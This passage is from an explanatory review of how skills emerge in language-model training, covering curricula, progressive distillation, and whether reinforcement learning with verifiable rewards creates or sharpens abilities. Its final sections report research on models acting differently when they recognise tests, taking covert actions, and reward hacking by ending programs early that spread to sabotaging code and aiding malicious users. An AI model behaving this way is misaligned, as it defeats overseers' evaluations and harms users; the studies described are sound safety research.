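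When each sequence contained four examples of each simple task and sixteen of the combined task, the models learned to solve the combined task from its own examples before they learned the simple tasks. Soon after learning the simple tasks, they could also answer the first combined problem in a sequence. When each sequence contained ten examples of each simple task and four of the combined task, they learned the combined task only after the simple ones. The order in which a model learns simple and combined tasks can therefore depend on how the data presents them, even when the tasks stay the same.

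### Problems that mark a level

A researcher can also let models determine which problems are simpler. Tang, Inamdar and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up*, arranged a series of models from weakest to strongest, M0 to Mn, and looked for problems that divide the series cleanly. A problem p is *transitional* at level k if

correct(M_i, p) = 0 for every i < k, and 1 for every i ≥ k.

Suppose six models attempt a problem and the results are wrong, wrong, right, right, right, right. The problem is transitional at level 2, because M2 is the first to solve it and every stronger model does too. If M3 had failed, the problem would not count. This rule removes many lucky answers, but if all six models answered by tossing a coin, 5 of the 64 possible patterns, about 8 per cent, would still look transitional.

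For mathematics, Tang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and chose six checkpoints with accuracies from 35 to 59 per cent. About 2,100 of 6,500 problems were transitional. They then trained fresh copies of the original model on these problems in ascending, random or descending order of level. Ascending order worked best, averaged over five seeds. It also beat random samples of all the training problems and orderings by problem length or number of solution steps. But for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, with checkpoints from its own training, ascending order only roughly matched random samples of all the problems.

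The chess experiments used Maia-2, a network that imitates players of different strengths. It takes a player's rating as input, and Tang and colleagues varied that rating to produce eleven levels. They counted a move as correct if it matched the top move from Stockfish, a strong chess program. Compared with random order, ascending order improved accuracy by 9.9 per cent on positions from ordinary games and by 6.0 per cent on puzzles. These gains are relative, so the first would raise an accuracy of 30 per cent to about 33. Ordering positions by the number of legal moves reduced accuracy by 7.3 per cent.

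In the main mathematics experiment, the levels came from one training run, so they link stages of training to stages of difficulty. In chess, all eleven levels came from the same weights, so their order doesn't show when Maia-2 learned to solve anything.

A higher level also doesn't have to build on a lower one. In mathematics, higher-level problems were longer and took more steps to solve, but they did not call for noticeably different arithmetic operations. Problems at the same level may not require a common skill; they may just be hard for the same models. The comparison of curricula also leaves out the time needed to make the checkpoints. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this took about 25 minutes, while training on one curriculum took about eight, so the series is worth making only if researchers can reuse it. Tang and colleagues had some success with reuse when they trained a small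 model on problems sorted by a family of larger models.

### Learning from a teacher's checkpoints

*Distillation* trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually a finished model. In *progressive distillation*, the student learns from a series of the teacher's checkpoints and then from the final version. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) investigated why a student can perform better after learning from a weaker teacher.

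Panigrahi and colleagues used a parity of six variables hidden among 100 inputs. The teacher had 50,000 hidden neurons and the student 100. The teacher's accuracy stayed flat for millions of steps, then jumped at around step 10 million. Each student learned from one intermediate checkpoint and then from the final teacher. The intermediate checkpoints came from the beginning, middle and end of the jump, at steps 9.7 million, 10.2 million and 10.8 million. Only the student that used the middle checkpoint reached 100 per cent accuracy.

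To find out what that checkpoint carried, they measured how strongly the teacher's output was related to each single input:

signal for x_j = |average of p(x) × x_j|,

where p(x) is the probability that the teacher gives to one of the two answers. Suppose a half-trained teacher gives that answer an average probability of 0.6 when x1 is +1 and 0.4 when x1 is −1. The signal for x1 is then 0.1. A perfect teacher's signal is zero, because a parity is unrelated to any single variable.

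During the jump, the teacher's signal was much stronger for the six relevant inputs than for the other 94, and it faded as training continued. The middle checkpoint's mistakes showed which inputs mattered. Panigrahi and colleagues sharpened the teacher's outputs until they were nearly all-or-nothing, so the students received almost no information about its confidence, and the useful information was in which answers it gave.

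In terms of leap complexity, the checkpoint's outputs contain single-variable parts that the true labels lack. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that this reduces the number of examples a simplified student needs. With an intermediate teacher, the weights on the k relevant variables stand out after a number of examples proportional to k² log m, where m is the student's width. From labels alone, the student would need on the order of d^(k−1) examples, where d is the total number of variables. For six relevant variables among 100, that is 10 billion, ignoring constants. A final teacher with a small remaining loss ε also gives a trace of the signal, but the student needs at least about 1/ε² examples to use it, so the number grows as the teacher's loss shrinks. At a loss of 0.01 it is 10,000 examples, and at 0.0001 it is 100 million. The proof assumes large batches, whereas the experiments used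 one example at a time.

Panigrahi and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT-style models, which fill in hidden words. They first used artificial sentences generated from a fixed grammar. The teacher's loss was flat at first, then fell quickly, then levelled off. Partway through the fall, the teacher depended most heavily on the words right next to the gap, which the researchers measured by hiding those words too and seeing how much the predictions changed. The checkpoint from that moment was the best single intermediate checkpoint for training a student. Students trained with several checkpoints ended up relying less on neighbouring words than students trained with the final teacher alone, and represented the grammar better. Progressive distillation also improved accuracy on text from Wikipedia and books.

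### A possible route and the actual one

The parity student and its teacher learned the same function in different ways. The student began by training on teacher outputs that indicated single variables. The teacher trained only on the correct labels, and the single-variable signal in its outputs became strong only during the jump, after most of the search was over. Someone who inferred the teacher's history from the student's would place this signal near the start of the teacher's training instead of near the end.

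The same pair shows why a failure can't establish a general need for an intermediate teacher. The narrow student did not reach full accuracy in the available time with either of the other two intermediate checkpoints, but the wide teacher needed no intermediate teacher. Any need for one therefore depends on network size and training time. POET's direct runs have the same limit, since another training method might not have got stuck at the gaps.

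If a model learned to carry faster after practicing sums without a carry, that too would show only that learning column sums can help. To find out whether a model trained on addition in the ordinary way relied on column sums to learn carrying, a researcher would still need checkpoints from that model's training and altered versions of the run, like those in which Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention in BERT.

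Leaving a simpler task out of training doesn't always prevent a network from practicing the skill involved. A network trained only on sums that require carrying still has to add 4 and 3 to work out the tens digit of "47+38". If it learns to carry anyway, it may have learned to add columns from these harder problems, and the researcher would have to look inside the network to find out.

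## Capabilities that appear in the later training of reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a series of steps before it gives its answer. Developers usually start with a language model that has finished pretraining, the *base model*, and train it further by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). Pretraining includes a great deal of mathematics and code, so the base model may already have had a capability that appears during RLVR but used it only rarely. In that case, pretraining explains most of the capability.

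### Counting successes over many attempts

To look for rare successes, researchers let a model try each problem many times. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a base model solves a problem with probability p = .005 per attempt, a single attempt nearly always fails, but pass@256 is about .72. If reinforcement learning then raises p to .9, users will see a large improvement on a problem that the base model could already solve occasionally.

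Researchers average pass@k over a set of problems, so a model can improve at small k while getting worse at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems with probability .1 per attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves 70 of them with probability .8 and never solves the other 30. Average pass@1 rises from .10 to .56, but average pass@256 falls from almost 1 to .70.

Guessing can inflate pass@k. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1024 of 0.64. A model that fails a problem in all 256 attempts may still be able to solve it, because that result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2 per cent.

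### Evidence that training makes rare successes common

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base or instruction-tuned models with their RLVR versions in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better when given one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts grew to tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

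To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model and the trained model had each solved 25 such problems. The base model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of them, and the trained model to 23. The programming results are further evidence against guessing, since a random program would almost never pass a full set of tests.

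Training increased both the number of problems the models solved on almost every attempt and the number they never solved. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell. Raising the randomness of the trained model's output to the base model's level did not close the gap between their pass@k scores at large k, so reduced variety explains only part of the gap.

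Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model would have produced the trained model's solutions. They used *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is low when a model assigns high probabilities to a text's tokens. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model. The counts of solved problems are stronger evidence, because the perplexity test covered only two problems and a low value doesn't mean that the base model would often write the same text. For example, a solution of 1,000 tokens with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 10^−79.

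Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, which had learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every value of k tested, which shows that pass@k can detect when training widens a model's range of abilities.

Base models also check their own work before any reinforcement learning. Among 2,048 attempts at the hardest AIME problems, Yue and colleagues found correct solutions in which a base model reconsidered earlier steps. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Shah and co-authors inserted errors into chains of reasoning and tested whether models could still reach the right answer. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model could do so on all six kinds of task after pretraining on 4 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning therefore does not have to create self-checking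 from scratch, though it may teach a model when checking is worthwhile.

### Combining functions the model already knows

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a made-up task so they would know what the model had already learned. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. One function might remove repeated neighbouring letters, turning "aab" into "ab", and another might write a string three times. Applying both in that order to "aab" gives "ababab".

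Researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correct solutions for single functions until it had learned what each function's name meant. Then they hid the definitions and applied reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only when its final string was correct. A problem's level is the number of functions it combines, so a Level 2 problem combines two. The test problems used functions that had not appeared during reinforcement learning.

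Practice on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90 per cent, but its accuracy on problems at Level 3 and above stayed near zero. When the reinforcement learning included Level 2 problems, accuracy rose on two levels the model had never practised, from 5 to about 30 per cent on Level 3 and from 1 to about 15 per cent on Level 4.

The researchers then compared this with *rejection fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate its own correct solutions. Trained this way on the same Level 2 problems, the model never scored above 2.6 per cent on Level 3. The gain from reinforcement learning therefore depended on the training method as well as the problems.

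At Level 5, the model trained on Levels 1 and 2 led the starting model by 4 percentage points at k = 1 and by about 25 at k = 1,024, whereas Yue and colleagues had found that the gap closed as k grew. The model's errors also changed. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the Level 3 responses ignored the combination altogether. After training on Level 2, that error disappeared, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes in applying a single function.

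The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the puzzle's basic arithmetic scored about 17 per cent with three numbers, and its score rose to 35 per cent after reinforcement learning on string combinations alone. A model trained on string combinations without that arithmetic failed completely. The basic skills were therefore a precondition in this experiment, whereas people have listed many other component tasks without showing that they are preconditions.

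### Starting from no successes at all

RLVR has an obvious difficulty with a problem that the model never solves. A common method, GRPO, scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If one of 16 attempts is correct and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is about 3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

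*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem for one family of programming puzzles, based on an old computer game called Manufactoria. The model writes a small program that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. For example, the program might have to accept only tapes that contain green, green, red, blue, blue. Sun and colleagues invented the programming language, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. Their starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each.

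Reinforcement learning that rewarded only fully correct programs made no progress, so the researchers first gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. Partial credit alone soon stopped helping, and they switched back to rewarding only fully correct programs. The model then solved less than 1 per cent of the problems for about 450 steps, after which its success rate rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent.

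The long plateau could end without a sudden discovery. Each training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts each, or 768 attempts. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the model would produce a correct program about once every 13 steps. Each success makes further successes more likely, so the success rate grows slowly at first and faster as successes become common. Checkpoints from the plateau could show whether the method was already forming then, as the rotation circuit was in the grokking experiments on modular addition.

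Partial credit provided the intermediate stage here, because programs that passed some tests led towards ones that passed all of them. On a harder family of puzzles, the partial scores rose a little, but no program passed every test. Easier puzzles could replace partial credit only if they resembled the target puzzles. Practice on recognising colour patterns led to success, but equally difficult practice on treating the colours as numbers did not.

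### Where the two sides disagree

Yue and colleagues mostly tested familiar kinds of problems that base models could often solve with enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues argue that training on such problems does little to make a model learn anything new, and that an average over easy and hard problems can hide new skills. They also count a new combination of known functions as a new skill. Someone who counts only methods with no known parts as new skills could accept all of their numbers and still disagree with their conclusion.

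Studies from 2026 disagree about when reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of problems in finite-field arithmetic. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) asked models to find a program that turns one coloured grid into another. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first.

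| Study | Combinations in earlier fine-tuning | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | none | practice on two functions raises accuracy on three from 5% to about 30% |
| *Select and Improve* | none | no improvement on chains of three to five problems |
| *Select and Improve* | chains of two | large improvement on chains of three to five |
| Ma and Anand | none | two-step programs stay at 0% |
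| *Composition-RL* | not controlled | with practice on joined pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model scores 69% on joined triples, against 40% without it |

*Select and Improve* describes its result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. The results may differ partly because Yuan and colleagues started with two functions, while the reinforcement learning in *Select and Improve* started with chains of at least three problems. If a model without practice in chaining gets each link right 20 per cent of the time, it completes a chain of two in 4 per cent of attempts but a chain of five in only 0.03 per cent, so it may never earn a reward on the longer chain.

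Ma and Anand's grid problems also differ from string problems in that the model must work out which operations would produce the result, rather than being told which functions to apply. Ma and Anand also removed shortcuts from their examples. For instance, flipping a grid left to right and then top to bottom can be replaced by a single half-turn. With examples that needed two steps, an 8-billion-parameter model reached a pass@64 of 18.3 per cent on two-step problems, compared with 0.6 per cent with examples that had shortcuts. Reinforcement learning then added about 2 points at k = 64 and nothing at k = 256 or above.

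There is more agreement that practising skills separately isn't enough for a model to learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found that gains on isolated mathematical skills did not reliably carry over to problems that combined them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found the same on other tasks. It also found that practice on combined tasks usually preserved or improved the separate skills.

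#### Following a new procedure through training

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, come closest to a developmental explanation of a new skill. They pretrained a transformer on chains of symbols in which each step replaces some symbols by fixed rules. They knew all the pretraining data and could check every step the model wrote. During RL post-training, they rewarded only correct final answers.

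The model first became more reliable at single replacements. It then began to merge several replacements into one valid step, by collapsing a sequence or carrying out independent replacements together, and reused these merged steps until they formed a stable set. With rejection fine-tuning, the model improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. When the researchers changed the pretraining, new strategies emerged only if the model had learned to organise single replacements into longer procedures. An explanation of these strategies should therefore include both pretraining and later training.

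Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result when Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model needed only 16 attempts to reach valid compressed solutions that the starting model rarely produced even in 1,024 attempts, 64 times as many.

#### Gains and losses in ordinary mathematics

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain how a model can learn to solve some new problems while solving fewer overall within k attempts when k is large. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problem set, with eight attempts per problem. Once one attempt in eight succeeds, the estimated success rate p is 1/8 and the estimated pass@256 is nearly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256 but still makes the model's output less varied. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the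 data, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

The estimate from eight attempts is rough. A problem with p = .005 has about a 4 per cent chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but its true pass@256 is .72.

After training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Chance accounts for some of these changes. If a model's probability of solving a problem on each attempt stays at .002, it has about a 60 per cent chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. A second experiment is therefore more convincing. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both harder test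 sets.

Those updates only made the sampled wrong answers less likely, without providing correct solutions to imitate. This shifts probability to other answers, including correct ones the base model would almost never have given. So a higher pass@256 shows that the model can reach more solutions in practice, but not that training built a new procedure.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the problems a model risks losing the ability to solve are those the base model solves only occasionally. If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, all eight attempts fail 96 per cent of the time, so the model is seldom trained on the correct solution it may be about to lose. The paper proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on such problems.

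Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, reproduced both gains and losses in coverage, the share of images a model can classify correctly within k attempts, with a small classifier of handwritten digits. They pretrained it on data in which some digits were much more common than others, then used reinforcement learning to train it on the rare digits. Coverage rose at first but later fell as the classifier forgot the common digits. A network that started from random weights did not lose coverage in this way.

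In language models, Nguyen and colleagues found that RLVR changed internal features very little. They could often approximate the trained model by assuming that its outputs changed in proportion to the changes in its weights. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise reports that training changed what models wrote without reshaping how they represented arithmetic errors internally. If this holds more widely, the features behind a reasoning model's abilities come mostly from earlier training, even when the model combines them in new ways.

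The earlier stages of training can also affect the result. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. The paper suggests that RLVR merely sharpens a model when earlier fine-tuning has already shown it solutions to the same questions. But 32 attempts are too few to rule out sharpening in this experiment too, since a problem that the model has a .005 chance of solving on each attempt has a pass@32 of only .15.

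Nguyen and colleagues still describe the question as under debate, and the evidence supports different answers for different tasks. On familiar mathematics, RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more frequent and loses some rare ones. It can build combinations that the starting model almost never produces on controlled tasks, provided the model has the parts and some early attempts earn a reward.

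### Awareness of being tested

The same question arises for behaviour that matters to safety. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that the share of a model's responses showing awareness of being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over an experimental training run.

Signs of awareness already appeared in 2 per cent of responses at the start, so training made the behaviour about ten times as frequent but did not create it. If every response independently had that 2 per cent chance, 100 responses would include at least one sign of awareness with probability .87. The timing doesn't show why the behaviour spread. The model may have become better at recognising tests, or it may have begun writing down suspicions that it had previously left out.

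The accompanying study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), changed the statements about being tested in the models' reasoning. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, when their reasoning described the situation as a test, and more when it did not. This is causal evidence about how trained models behave, but it does not show why their awareness of being tested grew during training. To find that out, researchers would have to repeat the training run with a change, such as fewer problems that look like tests.

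The study's main finding was that training against covert actions cut their rate in OpenAI's o3 from 13 to 0.4 per cent across a range of tests. Some of that fall may have come from models recognising the tests more often, in which case the rate in ordinary use would be higher than 0.4 per cent.

### From cheating on tasks to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an experiment with more control over training. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early so that its tests seemed to pass. The model received this information either in a prompt or through further training on invented documents. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable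 to these tricks.

The model began to behave worse on unrelated tests at about the same point in training that it learned to cheat. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage code. The timing suggests a connection, but longer reinforcement learning might have caused both.

The altered runs give better evidence. Preventing the model from cheating during training also prevented the wider misbehaviour. In other runs, the researchers let the model cheat but told it during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear. Knowing how to cheat was therefore not enough to produce the wider misbehaviour, which seems to have depended on the model learning to cheat in a setting where cheating was plainly unwanted.

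The researchers supplied knowledge of the tricks and chose environments where the tricks worked, so these runs don't show how often cheating leads to wider misbehaviour in normal development.

### What developers can trace and outsiders can check

Developers can compare private checkpoints and search their own training data. One example is in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Early versions of Opus 4 were too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set up the conversation. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to teach the model how to respond to such instructions. The missing dataset is a plausible cause, but testing this would require comparing two training runs that differ only in whether they include it.

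In the second case, an early version sometimes responded as if it were in a fictional scenario from Anthropic's earlier research on deceptive models. Transcripts from that research had entered the pretraining data. The scenario contained invented details that a model would be unlikely to produce by chance, so the match is good evidence that the behavior came from those transcripts.

Outsiders usually can't check such accounts. The two percentages from the OpenAI run don't show whether awareness of testing rose steadily or jumped, or whether another random seed would have given the same result. Outsiders also can't restart the run from an earlier checkpoint with different problems. Access to the finished model alone wouldn't let them do any of this, and many companies don't release the base model, so outsiders can't compare pass@k before and after reinforcement learning.

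Some research groups publish enough for others to check their claims. The materials for *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* include training checkpoints and success counts for each problem, for three random seeds. Others could use these to look for the training step at which a particular problem became unsolvable.

Olmo 3 allows the same kind of work on a whole model, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. To find out where self-checking comes from, a researcher could give the same problems to checkpoints from every stage and count how often each one corrects itself. Fine-tuning on worked examples could teach self-checking by imitation, as distillation does. One branch skips that fine-tuning and goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, so comparing the two branches would help separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning. The researcher could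 also search the training text for examples of self-correction, remove them, and restart training from an earlier checkpoint.

This work takes a lot of compute. Measuring pass@256 on 500 problems at 20 checkpoints requires 2.56 million responses, and repeating any training runs would add to that. Olmo 3 also has its own training recipe, so learning where its self-checking came from would not settle where a commercial model's came from.
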